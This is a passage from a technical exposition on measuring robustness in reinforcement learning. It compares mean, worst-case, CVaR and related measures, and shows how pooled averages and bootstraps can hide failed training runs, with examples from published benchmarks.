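Running more episodes per cell reduces the bias. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the standard error and, if the environments are equally hard, also halves the bias. Training more runs reduces the bias of W_env but not that of W_run. Suppose all runs have the same true return in ten equally hard environments, episode returns have a standard deviation of 40, and each cell averages 20 episodes. The standard error of a cell is then 8.9, so each run's minimum is 13.8 points too low on average. Averaging the minima of fifty runs instead of five makes the estimate more precise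 but leaves this bias unchanged. W_env averages over runs before taking the minimum, so its bias is 6.2 points with five runs and 1.9 with fifty.

Real runs also differ in which environments they handle well or badly. The c(s, e) term in the model of the return array represents these differences. They are part of what the tester wants to measure with W_run, but they add further error to W_env because a different five runs might have had a different worst environment.

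The bias matters most when it differs between methods. Suppose two methods both have an expected return of 50 in each of ten environments. One method's returns vary little between episodes, so its measured mean in each environment has a standard error of 5. The other's vary more, which gives a standard error of 20. Their expected measured minima are 42.3 and 19.2, so the steadier method appears 23 points better in its worst environment. Steadiness may be valuable, but a tester who wants to reward it should measure it directly. A method gains the same false advantage if it gets more episodes per environment or if its minimum is taken over fewer environments. The mean shifted return does not have this problem, because noise makes it less precise but does not bias it.

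### Testing the selected environment again

The remedy is to use separate episodes to choose the environment and to measure the return in it. The tester runs the whole grid, finds the environment with the lowest measured return, and tests the policy there again with new evaluation seeds. The reported worst case uses only the new episodes, so the bad luck that helped to select the environment does not affect it.

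The new estimate is unbiased for the selected environment, but that may not be the hardest one. In the example with true returns of 50 and 60, the tester selects the wrong environment about 24 per cent of the time, so the expected result of the second test is 52.4. The expected results of the two tests lie on either side of the true minimum:

48.0 ≤ 50 ≤ 52.4

This ordering always holds for the minimum over the grid, and reporting both numbers helps readers judge how much the selection matters. In any one experiment, the two results can still come out in the opposite order by chance.

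Retesting the five or ten environments with the lowest returns reduces the risk of missing the hardest one. Taking the minimum of the new results brings back some of the downward bias, though less when the new tests are long. Running another set of episodes in the environment with that minimum would remove the remaining bias.

The definition of the worst case determines what counts as fresh data. For W_run, the tester should retest each policy in its own worst environment and average the new results over the runs. For W_env, new episodes from the same policies remove only the episode noise. The five runs may have been unusually weak in the selected environment, and checking this requires other training runs. A tester who cannot train more runs could use half of the existing ones to choose the environment and the other half to measure the return there.

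W_run requires relatively few extra episodes. With ten runs and 1,000 environments, a first pass of five episodes for each run in each environment takes 50,000 episodes. Giving each run another 500 episodes in its worst environment adds 5,000.

### RRLS

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark meant to standardise worst-case tests, which had no common procedure at the time. It contains six simulated robots, each with uncertainty sets of one, two or three physical parameters. For HalfCheetah, the largest set covers friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (reference value 0.4), torso mass from 0.1 to 7.0 (reference value 6.36) and back-thigh mass from 0.1 to 3.0 (reference value 1.53).

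Some of these ranges are extreme. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the mass of the front left leg can reach 3.0, 75 times its reference value of 0.04. For Hopper, the published range of torso mass ends at 3.0, below the reference value of 3.53, so the set does not contain the nominal environment. A worst-case return depends heavily on such limits because the hardest environments often lie at the edge of a range.

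The benchmark's code, published by the research group SuReLI, divides each range into ten equal segments, so a set with three parameters gives 1,000 test environments. In its main experiments, *RRLS* trained five methods on five of the robots with ten seeds each, then tested every policy for five episodes in each environment of the three-parameter sets.

Two of the five methods show best how the mean and the worst case can diverge. Both build on TD3, a standard training algorithm. Domain randomisation draws new parameters from the uncertainty set for each training episode, which amounts to maximising the average return. M2TD3 trains the policy against parameters that a second learned component chooses to make the return low. The unnormalised returns, averaged over ten runs, were:

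| Robot | Average: domain randomisation | Average: M2TD3 | Worst case: domain randomisation | Worst case: M2TD3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 7,501 | 5,577 | 20 | 2,323 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,170 | 4,001 | 2,211 | 2,032 |
| Hopper | 1,688 | 1,193 | 245 | 274 |
| HumanoidStandup | 110,940 | 109,598 | 64,887 | 71,901 |
| Walker | 4,611 | 4,311 | 1,318 | 2,214 |

Domain randomisation has the higher average return on all five robots, and M2TD3 has the higher worst-case return on four. The evidence that the ranking reverses is strong only on Ant, where M2TD3's worst-case lead of 2,303 is more than nine times its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations. On each of the other four robots, the worst-case difference is less than two standard errors. On HumanoidStandup, for example, M2TD3 leads by 7,014, but the standard deviations between runs are 24,317 and 30,049.

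The main tables of *RRLS* give normalised scores instead:

score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

Here v is the method's return, and the other two values are the returns of TD3 and M2TD3. TD3, which is trained only at the reference parameters, always scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 whenever it beats TD3. The size of one point depends on the gap between their returns, which is uncertain. In the worst-case table for HumanoidStandup, one point equals 7,324 units of return, and M2TD3's score is 1.0 ± 3.32. The gap also differs between the average and worst-case tables, so readers cannot subtract a score in one from a score in the other.

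The published description is compatible with more than one order of averaging. It includes averages over seeds and episodes for each environment, which fits W_env, but also worst-case scores averaged over ten runs, which fits W_run. The difference could be large here because, under W_run, each run's minimum is the lowest of 1,000 measurements, each based on only five episodes. The environments are not equally hard, so the downward bias is probably well below the 3.24 standard errors in the table above, but it would still be larger for methods whose returns vary more between episodes.

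*RRLS* also includes a dynamic test, in which the policy faces an adversary that acts during the episode. NR-MDP, which trains against an adversary that disturbs the robot's actions, earned about 10,990 on HalfCheetah against its own adversary. RARL, which trains against an adversary that applies forces to the body, earned −74 on HalfCheetah against its own. *RRLS* cautions against ranking NR-MDP above RARL on this basis, because the two adversaries have different powers. A trained adversary also may not have found the most damaging disturbances, so the return against it is another upper bound on the true worst case. In the static test, NR-MDP had the lowest worst-case return of the five methods on every robot, including −819 on HalfCheetah.

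### Searching for bad environments

Grids become impractical as the number of parameters grows. With ten values per parameter, six parameters give a million environments, so testing a single policy for five episodes in each would take five million episodes. Random sampling needs fewer episodes but can easily miss rare failures. If a policy fails in one environment out of a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 environments has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, warn that random sampling can severely underestimate how often a trained agent fails, and they use an adversarial search to look for failures instead.

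In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues (2019) searched for mazes that trained agents could not solve. The agents had to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes seen from a first-person view. They had reached human-level average performance on mazes from a random generator. When the researchers optimised the maze layout to make the agents do badly, they found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal. High average performance had hidden these failures because the generator rarely produced such mazes, or because they had little weight in the average.

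Many of the failures also transferred to other agents, including some with quite different network architectures. This suggests that the search found weaknesses common to the training approach, not just quirks of one policy. When comparing methods, it is therefore worth testing the other policies in environments found by attacking one of them.

IWOCS (incremental worst-case search) is a more recent search method by Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson. It first trains a policy in one environment, then searches the uncertainty set for the environment in which that policy has the lowest return. It trains another policy there, combines the policies trained so far by using the lowest of their value estimates in each state, and searches again. The process stops when the search finds no return lower than the value estimates predict, or when the training budget runs out.

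IWOCS searches for the worst environment with CMA-ES, an optimisation method that needs only measured returns, not gradients. CMA-ES draws a batch of environments from a normal distribution over the parameters, measures the policy's return in each, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the environments with the lowest returns, and repeats. This concentrates most of the tests near environments where the policy does badly, though the search can still settle on one that is only locally the worst.

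Zouitine and colleagues compared this with a variant that searches a plain grid. They used eleven combinations of robot and uncertainty set, with two or three parameters and ten seeds each. On a normalised worst-case scale where M2TD3 scores 1, policies trained with grid search averaged 2.04 and those trained with CMA-ES averaged 1.88. Grid search did better in nine of the eleven cases, CMA-ES did better in one, and they tied in one. A grid is still practical for sets this small, and a more sophisticated search had little to gain. The comparison may also favour grid search because the final worst-case test used a uniform grid too. The results do not show how the two methods would compare with ten parameters, where a grid is impractical.

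The paper also lists the worst environments found for each seed on HumanoidStandup with two uncertain masses. For the initial policy, the search selected the same environment in all ten seeds, with masses of 7.21 and 14.41. *RRLS* lists an uncertainty set for this robot that extends to 8.0 and 16.0, and all the selected values fit a grid that uses the lower end of each of ten equal segments. If the search used that grid, the selected environment has the largest value of both masses on it, and the true worst case could be among the heavier bodies in the set, which went untested.

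After one round of retraining, the searches no longer agreed on the worst environment. It was still the same corner in four seeds, but a different environment in each of the other six. Such differences between runs make W_run lower than W_env, though noise in the measured returns can also change which environment comes out lowest. In one of the four seeds that stayed at the corner, the table lists two returns for the same policy in that environment, 158,100 as the result of training and 56,700 as the result of the search. At most one of these can be the policy's expected return there, and a second test on fresh episodes would show which is closer.

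The lowest return found by a search is an upper bound on the true worst case, just like the minimum over a grid. If a search finds an environment where the policy earns 12, and the result holds up on fresh episodes, then the policy's worst case is no better than about 12. Failing to find such an environment is much weaker evidence that the worst case is above 12, since a longer search might have found one. A search that tries thousands of environments with a few episodes each is also especially likely to select an environment where the policy's returns were low by chance.

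If the tester searches for bad environments only for the candidate, the baseline's worst-case return will look better than it is. In a fair comparison, the tester gives every policy the same number of search episodes, pools all the environments found, and tests every policy in each of them with fresh episodes. The pooled environments should stay out of the mean shifted return unless the tester chooses weights for them, because the search picked them for difficulty rather than for how likely they are in use.

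## Measures between the mean and the minimum

The mean shifted return weights all environments equally, while the worst-case return depends only on the worst one. Other measures give bad outcomes extra weight without depending on a single outcome. Researchers can apply each of these measures to episodes, environments or training runs, and this choice matters as much as the formula.

### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

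The 10 per cent *quantile* of a set of scores is the lowest score with at least 10 per cent of the set at or below it. Each method in the example table has 20 cells, so its quantile is the second-lowest cell, which is 39 for the baseline and 49 for the candidate. The candidate's lowest cell is 12, from its fifth run with the heavy torso. The quantile would still be 49 if that cell were 48 or −500, because it does not depend on how far below it the lower scores are.

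*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages the scores in the tail instead. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X), the value at risk, is the α-quantile of X. CVaR approaches the mean as α approaches 1 and the minimum as α approaches 0. Ties can cause trouble in small samples. The baseline's third- and fourth-lowest cells are both 41, so at α = 15 per cent the formula averages four cells instead of three. The figures below average exactly the stated fraction of the 20 cells.

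| Worst fraction | Cells | Baseline | Candidate | Candidate's advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1 | 38.0 | 12.0 | −26.0 |
| 10% | 2 | 38.5 | 30.5 | −8.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 39.75 | 40.75 | +1.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 47.6 | 53.2 | +5.6 |
| 100% | 20 | 56.8 | 64.0 | +7.2 |

The result of the comparison reverses at a fraction of about 18 per cent. The data give no reason to prefer 20 per cent to 10, so a tester who picks the fraction after seeing the results can choose the winner. Testers should fix the fraction in advance or report several. The result also depends on whether they use a quantile or CVaR. At 10 per cent, the quantile favours the candidate by 10 points, while CVaR favours the baseline by 8.

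### Episodes, environments or runs

The 20 cells mix two kinds of variation. Their CVaR describes the bad outcomes for someone who trains one policy and then meets one environment drawn at random from the grid. Other populations give different results:

| Population | Tail | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Environments, each averaged over runs | Worst quarter (one environment) | 40.2 | 53.0 |
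| Environments within each run, then averaged over runs | Worst half (two environments) | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| Training runs, each averaged over environments | Worst fifth (one run) | 56.0 | 49.0 |

When the worst fifth is taken over training runs, the baseline leads by 7 points. With five runs, the worst fifth is a single run, and any smaller fraction gives the same result. A CVaR over runs differs from the minimum only when there are enough runs for the tail to include more than one.

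CVaR over episodes describes how a single trained policy performs in its worst episodes in one environment. It cannot be computed from the example table because each cell is already an average over episodes.

In their 2019 reliability metrics, Chan and colleagues keep these populations apart by separately measuring variation over time within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated episodes of a fixed policy. For each, they measure spread with the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). This range leaves out the tails, so they also measure risk with CVaR. They do not treat shifted environments as a separate source of variation. When there are several tasks, they rank the algorithms within each task and average the ranks.

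Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per algorithm and task, and tested each final policy for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their final policies did relatively poorly on both spread and risk (CVaR). However, both metrics were divided by the algorithm's own median performance. As with retention ratios, dividing CVaR by the median favours algorithms with a low median, so a poor rank for SAC does not mean that its worst episodes earned less than those of other algorithms.

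### Weighting environments by rank

CVaR weights all outcomes in the tail equally and ignores the rest. You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, replace this sharp cut-off with weights that decline gradually. They rank the environments by the policy's expected return in each. An environment's rank x is the probability that a randomly drawn environment gives the policy the same return or less, so x is close to 0 for the worst environments and 1 for the best. The weight is

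W(x) = (k + 1) · (1 − x)^k

and the measure is the average of the weighted returns over the distribution of environments. Users choose k according to how much they care about bad environments. Setting k to 0 gives the mean, and raising it moves the measure towards the minimum. The worst fraction q of environments gets a share of 1 − (1 − q)^(k+1) of the total weight. For the worst tenth, this is 10 per cent at k = 0, 19 per cent at k = 1 and 90 per cent at k = 21.

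With four equally likely environments and k = 1, the weights from worst to best are 0.4375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.0625. Applying them within each run of the example table and averaging over runs gives 50.8 for the baseline and 57.3 for the candidate. At k = 21, the scores are 40.2 and 43.4. The candidate's lead shrinks from 7.2 to 6.5 to 3.2 points as k rises, but no value of k reverses it. This measure gives each run a fifth of the total weight, whereas the 10 per cent CVaR over cells gives half its weight to a single cell of the candidate's fifth run.

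You et al. compared six training methods on six simulated robots, with six seeds each. They drew 100 test environments per robot from normal distributions over two physical parameters, such as density and friction. On Hopper, EPOpt, which trains on the worst few of its collected episodes, had the lowest average return of the six methods, at 1,455, but the third-highest average over the worst 10 per cent, at 664. A version of domain randomisation ranked second on average return, with 1,993, and fourth on the worst 10 per cent, with 593. The order of these two methods on the worst 10 per cent is weak evidence, because the 71-point difference between them is far smaller than the standard deviations between seeds, 496 and 367.

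The published results for k = 21 also differ from the definition. The formula ranks environments by expected return, but the table gives the average of the worst 10 per cent of *trajectories* (single episodes), which can include unlucky episodes from easy environments.

### Subtracting the spread

A *lower confidence bound* subtracts a multiple of the spread from the average:

LCB = P − α · σ

Here P is the average return, σ is a measure of spread, and α now sets the size of the penalty. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) recommend this measure for the episodes of a single policy. Their motivating example is a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs about once a week. Another robot cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day. Many users would prefer the second robot, but both have the same expected return.

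Despite its name, this bound reflects the spread of the policy's returns, not statistical confidence in the average. Running more test episodes reduces the standard error of P without reducing that spread.

The comparison depends on the choice of σ. Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their own median, because a few outliers hardly affect it. For the same reason, it can miss rare failures. Suppose the first robot earns 100 on good days and 0 on the 15 per cent of days that are bad, and the second earns 85 every day. Both have a mean of 85 and a median absolute deviation of 0, so they score the same for every α. The standard deviation distinguishes them (35.7 and 0), as does the 15 per cent CVaR (0 and 85).

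The same thing happens with the seed-level scores in the example table. The median absolute deviation is 1 for both methods, even though one of the candidate's runs scored 49 and the others 67 to 69, so the candidate keeps its 7.2-point lead for every α. If the standard deviation is used instead, which is 0.8 for the baseline and 8.4 for the candidate, the baseline moves ahead once α exceeds about 0.95.

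However, a bound based on the standard deviation also penalises unusually good results. If five runs all score 50, the bound is 50. If one of them improves to 100, the mean rises to 60 and the standard deviation to 22.4, so with α = 1 the bound falls to 37.6. CVaR never falls when one outcome improves and the others stay the same.

Flageat and colleagues tested each policy for 256 episodes with the same kind of noise as in training, then took the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half) over ten seeds. On Ant with random starting states, SAC scored 7,269 at α = 0, and evolution strategies, which search by randomly perturbing the policy's weights, scored 5,306. At α = 2,000, the order reversed, with 3,646 for SAC and 4,627 for evolution strategies. The median absolute deviations were only 1.70 and 0.31, so the order reverses only for users who would give up roughly 1,400 points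 of average return to reduce the typical deviation by one point, which few would accept. The interquartile mean also discards the lowest quarter of the seeds, so the final score gives little information about failed training runs.

### Two mixtures in published tests

*Robust-AUC* combines a quantile with a mean. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) introduced it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* because robust reinforcement learning had no standard measure. They plot the return at 20 values of one physical parameter, such as friction. Each point is the 10 per cent quantile of the returns from 100 episodes, 20 from each of five training runs. They then divide the area under the curve by the width of the parameter's range, which gives the curve's average height.

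The measure is therefore pessimistic about episodes and runs but averages over environments. If one of the five runs fails completely at some friction value, its episodes are the lowest 20 of the 100. The 10 per cent quantile falls in the middle of them, so the failed run determines the height of the curve at that point. With 20 runs and the same number of episodes from each, one failed run would supply only 5 per cent of the episodes, and the quantile might not reflect it. But a failure in a narrow part of the friction range has little effect on the area, even if every run fails there.

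The average also depends on the limits of the range. In the pole-balancing tasks, the tested pole mass runs from 0.1, the value used in training, to 10.0. With uniform weights, half of the weight goes to poles more than fifty times heavier than the training pole.

Tail measures have since spread to tests of language-model agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on retrieving and cleaning records from a simulated data service that returns errors and duplicates. Each model made ten attempts at each of five tasks and received a score from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of its records. The seeds control the simulated service, so they are evaluation seeds, and the results do not measure variation between training runs.

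| | Mean | Worst 20% (CVaR) | Lowest score | Share of attempts scoring at least 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 0.60 |

The means are almost equal, but GPT-5 reached a high score more often and had the worse failures. The CVaR averages each model's ten worst attempts. GPT-5's ten include a score of zero, and the other nine average about 0.80, the same as Claude Haiku's ten. The difference in CVaR therefore comes from one attempt in 50 and might not appear if the test were repeated.

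### When the worst case should decide

The argument for ranking methods by worst-case return needs three premises:

1. The deployment environment lies somewhere in a known set, but nobody knows how likely each possibility is.
2. Gains in other environments cannot make up for a failure.
3. The test grid represents the set.

You et al. dispute the first premise. They argue that the worst case is usually extremely rare, like extreme weather for a self-driving car, and that ranking by it is too conservative. A method that does slightly better in a blizzard would rank higher even if it did much worse in all other weather. A defender of worst-case ranking can reply that past data contain few rare events, so estimates of their frequency are unreliable.

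You and colleagues also prove that a policy optimised for an estimated distribution of environments loses at most ε on their measure if the estimate is close enough to the truth. But the permitted error in the estimate is of order ε^d, where d is the number of uncertain parameters. With three parameters, halving ε divides the permitted error by eight. The guarantee therefore helps most when there are few parameters and plenty of data about them.

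CVaR is useful when the environments' frequencies are only partly known. The CVaR over environments is also the lowest possible weighted mean if each environment's true probability is at most 1/α times its assumed one. At α = 0.5, any environment may be up to twice as common as assumed. As α approaches 0, the limit disappears and CVaR becomes the minimum. A tester can therefore choose α based on how wrong the assumed frequencies could be, which is easier to defend than using 10 per cent out of habit.

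The second premise is plausible when a failure destroys the robot or injures someone. The mean would also account for such damage if the reward function fully penalized it, but reward functions often don't. For example, in a walking task that ends when the robot falls, a fall lowers the return only by the reward the robot would have earned afterwards, regardless of the cost of repairs.

Even so, the premise is about failures, and the minimum ranks methods even when none of them fails. If 30 points is enough for safe operation, a method with a worst-case score of 53 is no safer than one with a worst-case score of 40. The premise more directly supports setting a minimum acceptable score and using another measure to choose among the methods that reach it.

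The third premise is often the weakest. A grid can miss the hardest environment or include one that will never occur, and noise makes the measured minimum too low. Tail averages depend less on any single measurement, but repeating a setting in the grid can change them, while the minimum stays the same apart from noise. If the heavy torso appears five times in the example grid, with the same returns each time, the 20 per cent CVaR over cells becomes 45.0 for the baseline and 26.4 for the candidate. The candidate's 1-point lead becomes an 18.6-point deficit, although the repeats add no information about either method.

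### When the mean should decide

The argument for the mean holds only if we know roughly how often each environment occurs and good results can offset bad ones. Both conditions hold for a warehouse operator who runs hundreds of robots and cares about the total number of parcels moved. Gains on dry floors can make up for losses on slippery ones.

A lack of better proposals is not enough to make equal weights satisfy the first premise. The premise is unnecessary, however, when one method has the higher average over runs in every environment, because that method then has the higher mean under any weights. This is true of the candidate in all four environments of the example table. The measures disagree there because of the candidate's fifth run.

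The second premise must therefore hold between runs as well as environments. It does if the warehouse deploys all five policies and their outputs are added together, but not for a customer who receives only the fifth policy and gets no benefit from the other four. If the developer can test the policies before deployment and discard the fifth, its low score matters less, and the relevant quantity is the selected policy's performance on fresh episodes.

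Gains in some environments can also fail to offset losses in others when they affect different people. A delivery robot can have a higher mean return because it is faster for most customers, but that does not help a customer whose gravel drive it cannot cross.

### A hard case: one setting for six tasks

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compares algorithms that must use the same hyperparameters in every environment. Hyperparameters are settings the user fixes before training, such as the step size, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. The environments are six small control tasks rather than shifted versions of one task, but the same choice between mean and minimum arises.

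The benchmark first scores every setting in every environment, using each run's percentile among all runs in that environment, across algorithms and settings. It then selects the setting with the highest average score and tests it with many new runs. Patterson and colleagues collected 250 runs for every combination of algorithm, setting and environment. They then resampled these runs to simulate 10,000 repetitions of the benchmark, each using only three runs per combination in the selection step.

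When Patterson and colleagues selected settings by the mean, the one chosen for DeepQ, a neural-network algorithm, did worse than random actions in two of the six environments, Cliff World and Lunar Lander. This seems a good reason to select by the minimum instead. They tried that too, choosing the setting with the highest score in its worst environment.

The minimum also distorted the choice of settings. Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, was the worst environment for many settings of DQN, an algorithm closely related to DeepQ. For DeepQ, it was Mountain Car. Patterson and colleagues conclude that these two tasks probably determined most of the choices, regardless of performance on Lunar Lander, where both algorithms' results still varied widely. Improving DQN on Cartpole would raise its minimum score a lot, while slightly improving it on Acrobot would not raise it at all. Scores are also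 relative to the other runs on the same task, so an algorithm's "worst" environment may be one where its competitors are strong.

The choice of measure also matters within a single environment. For DQN on Cartpole, the best step size was 2⁻¹⁰ when judged by the best runs, 2⁻⁹ by the mean and 2⁻⁷ by the worst runs. With the default settings, about 70 per cent of the runs had returns around 20 and the rest around 250. The 10 per cent CVaR over these runs would be about 20, and it would stay there even if the share of low-return runs fell to 20 per cent, so CVaR with a low tail fraction can miss a large improvement in reliability.

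One argument for the minimum is that the benchmark's conclusions varied less between repetitions when it selected by the worst environment. The main text describes the reduction as slight, but the appendix describes it as much larger. The variation may have fallen because the same environment was the hardest in most repetitions, so the selection depended on a stable comparison. But stability is useful only if the rule measures what the user cares about, and a rule based on Cartpole alone could also be stable. The overall ranking was also already stable, since selection by the mean put the four algorithms in the same order in all 10,000 repetitions.

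## How pooled averages hide failed training runs

A *pooled average* combines a method's returns across all seeds, environments and episodes into one number. It can be high even if some training runs failed. A run counts as *failed* if its score is below a stated threshold or below the score of its comparison run. In the example table, the candidate's fifth run failed by the second criterion, with a seed-level score of 49.0 compared with 57.0 for the baseline's fifth run. The candidate still has a higher average than the baseline in all four environments.

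### How good runs offset a failed one

Subtracting the baseline's score from the candidate's for each seed and environment gives:

| Training seed | Low friction | High friction | Heavy torso | Weak motors | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +10 | +12 | +11 | +11 | +11 |
| 2 | +11 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +11 |
| 3 | +10 | +11 | +11 | +12 | +11 |
| 4 | +9 | +12 | +11 | +12 | +11 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −41 | +19 | −8 |
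| Average | +7.0 | +8.4 | +0.6 | +12.8 | +7.2 |

With the heavy torso, the first four runs gain 44 points in total and the fifth loses 41, leaving a net gain of 3 points, or an average of 0.6 per run. The fifth run could have scored as low as 9 without pulling the candidate's average below the baseline's.

More generally, if a share f of the runs each lose L points and the others each gain g, the average gain is

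(1 − f) · g − f · L

If a fraction f of runs fail and lose L each, while the rest gain g each, the average is positive as long as L is less than g · (1 − f)/f. A failed run can therefore lose up to four times what a good run gains before the average turns negative if one run in five fails, and up to 19 times if one in twenty fails. Training more runs makes the estimate of this average more precise, but the gains still offset the losses.

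Gains and losses in different environments also offset each other within a run. The fifth run's 19-point gain with weak motors makes up for nearly half of its loss with the heavy torso, so even seed-level scores can hide a policy's failure in one environment.

A table of environment averages cannot reveal a failed run because it does not show which scores came from the same policy. If the candidate's third and fifth runs swapped their scores in the two friction environments, the fifth would have 82, 75, 12 and 60, for a seed-level score of 57.25, and the third would have 60.75. All five candidate runs would now score higher than their comparison runs, but every environment average would stay the same.

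Adding standard deviations helps only a little. The candidate's heavy-torso scores have a standard deviation of 24.4, against 1.6 for the baseline, which should make a reader suspicious. But five runs scoring 25, 40, 56, 71 and 86 would have the same average of 55.6 and nearly the same standard deviation, 24.2, even though they are evenly spread and no single run is far below the others.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies on HalfCheetah in winds outside the training range. A policy that receives only the current observation averaged 5,725 over five seeds, with a standard error of 1,625. A policy that also receives recent observations and actions averaged 8,760, with a standard error of 162. The first standard error implies a standard deviation of about 3,600 between runs, but we can't tell from it whether one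 run collapsed or all five differed widely.

### Examples from published results

One successful run can also raise the average enough to hide failed ones. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, lists the return for every training seed. On a pick-and-place task for a simulated robot arm, an evolved version of SAC had returns of 2887.3, 2.9 and 3.9. The average is about 965, but none of the three runs was near it. The paper describes such results as a solution "that sometimes trains". On another task, the baseline returned −200.0 with all ten seeds, while the evolved program averaged −144.9. Two of the evolved program's ten runs also ended at −200.0.

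In the same tables, one gain in average return came mostly from preventing failures. On a lunar-landing task, the baseline's returns ranged from −31.6 to 180.0 and one of its three policies crashed, while all three evolved policies landed. A user might value avoiding a crash more than gaining a few points in every run.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) tests agents trained to reach any chosen square on an 8-by-8 grid. With one standard training rule, the success rate averaged 0.44 over 20 seeds and ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. A second version, which practised more often on goals at the edge of the grid, averaged 0.46, but its worst run scored 0.15.

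Dash tested every policy from every starting square for every goal, in a grid without randomness, so the range comes entirely from training and not from chance in testing. The test grid was the same as the training grid, so the experiment shows how far apart runs can be before any environment shift, but gives no evidence about its effects.

Averaging over goals also hid failures. For each goal, Dash calculated the share of neighbouring squares from which the policy steps onto the goal. If the share is zero, the policy cannot reach the goal from anywhere else. Flagging goals with a share of at most one half caught about 93 per cent of those with low success rates (recall 0.929), and about 92 per cent of the flagged goals had low success rates (precision 0.921).

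Gains in some training runs can almost exactly cancel losses in others when the results are averaged. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on its own answers to mathematics problems. One method kept only answers that agreed with the majority among eight attempts. Over three training seeds, the model's accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points. The average change of +0.07 points suggests the method had no effect, but one run improved and two got worse. On competition problems, the changes were +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and did not test a shifted environment, so it shows how averaging can hide failed runs but provides little evidence about robots.

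Xu and colleagues found that gains on some problems can also offset losses on others within a single run. STaR, a method that keeps only answers matching the known solution, raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 problems, but the model stopped solving 106 problems that it had solved before training. When they repeatedly tested an untrained copy of the model, it lost a median of 8 problems, so measurement noise explains only a small part of the 106.

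The three dependence gaps in *Why2Speak* average +0.029, but one of them is negative. The spread between runs is larger than the difference between the two reward objectives.

Some experiments find smaller differences between seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) tested four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data in four simulated environments. The variance of the success rate between seeds averaged 0.0025 to 0.0043 per environment, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 13 in Dash's experiment. However, these variances are averaged over many hyperparameter settings, so they could hide a few unstable settings among many stable ones.

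### False precision from shared policies

Pooling also makes an average look more precise than it is. Each method in the example table has 400 test episodes, but they come from only five independent training runs, with 80 episodes each.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. They describe it with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For groups of m observations,

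design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. For test episodes, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. In the earlier hypothetical example, the standard deviation was 10 between runs and 20 between episodes of one policy, so ρ is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. With 80 episodes per policy, the design effect is

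1 + 79 · 0.2 = 16.8

The 400 episodes estimate the method's average about as precisely as 24 independent episodes would (400/16.8). Treating all 400 as independent gives a standard error of √(500/400), or 1.1 points. The correct value is √(100/5 + 400/400), or 4.6 points.

More episodes from the same five policies could raise the effective number of independent observations to at most 25 (5/0.2), while 400 episodes spread over ten policies give about 45.

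The formula uses the same correlation for every pair of episodes from a policy, which is a simplification when the episodes come from different environments. The correlation can also differ between methods. In the example table, the baseline's seed-level scores span 2 points and the candidate's span 20, but five runs are too few to estimate either correlation well.

Testers can avoid estimating the correlation by treating each training run as one unit. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this in reporting how often policies reach the second phase of a task. The reported share pools 2,500 test episodes, but its uncertainty interval comes from a *bootstrap* over the 50 training seeds. Such a bootstrap draws 50 runs at random with replacement, keeps all the episodes from each drawn run together, and recalculates the result. Repeating this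 thousands of times shows how much the result would vary across other sets of runs.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very small samples. In the example table, drawing five runs with replacement from the candidate's five leaves out the failed run about a third of the time and includes it one or more times otherwise, so the interval depends heavily on the one failure that happened to occur.

A common version of the bootstrap can again make an average look more precise than it is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend a *stratified* bootstrap for benchmarks with many tasks, which draws runs separately for each task. This makes sense for Atari games because each game has its own training runs. In a robustness test, however, each policy has a cell in every environment, so drawing cells separately for each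 environment would treat cells from the same policy as independent. This gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the candidate's average, while drawing whole runs gives 3.4.

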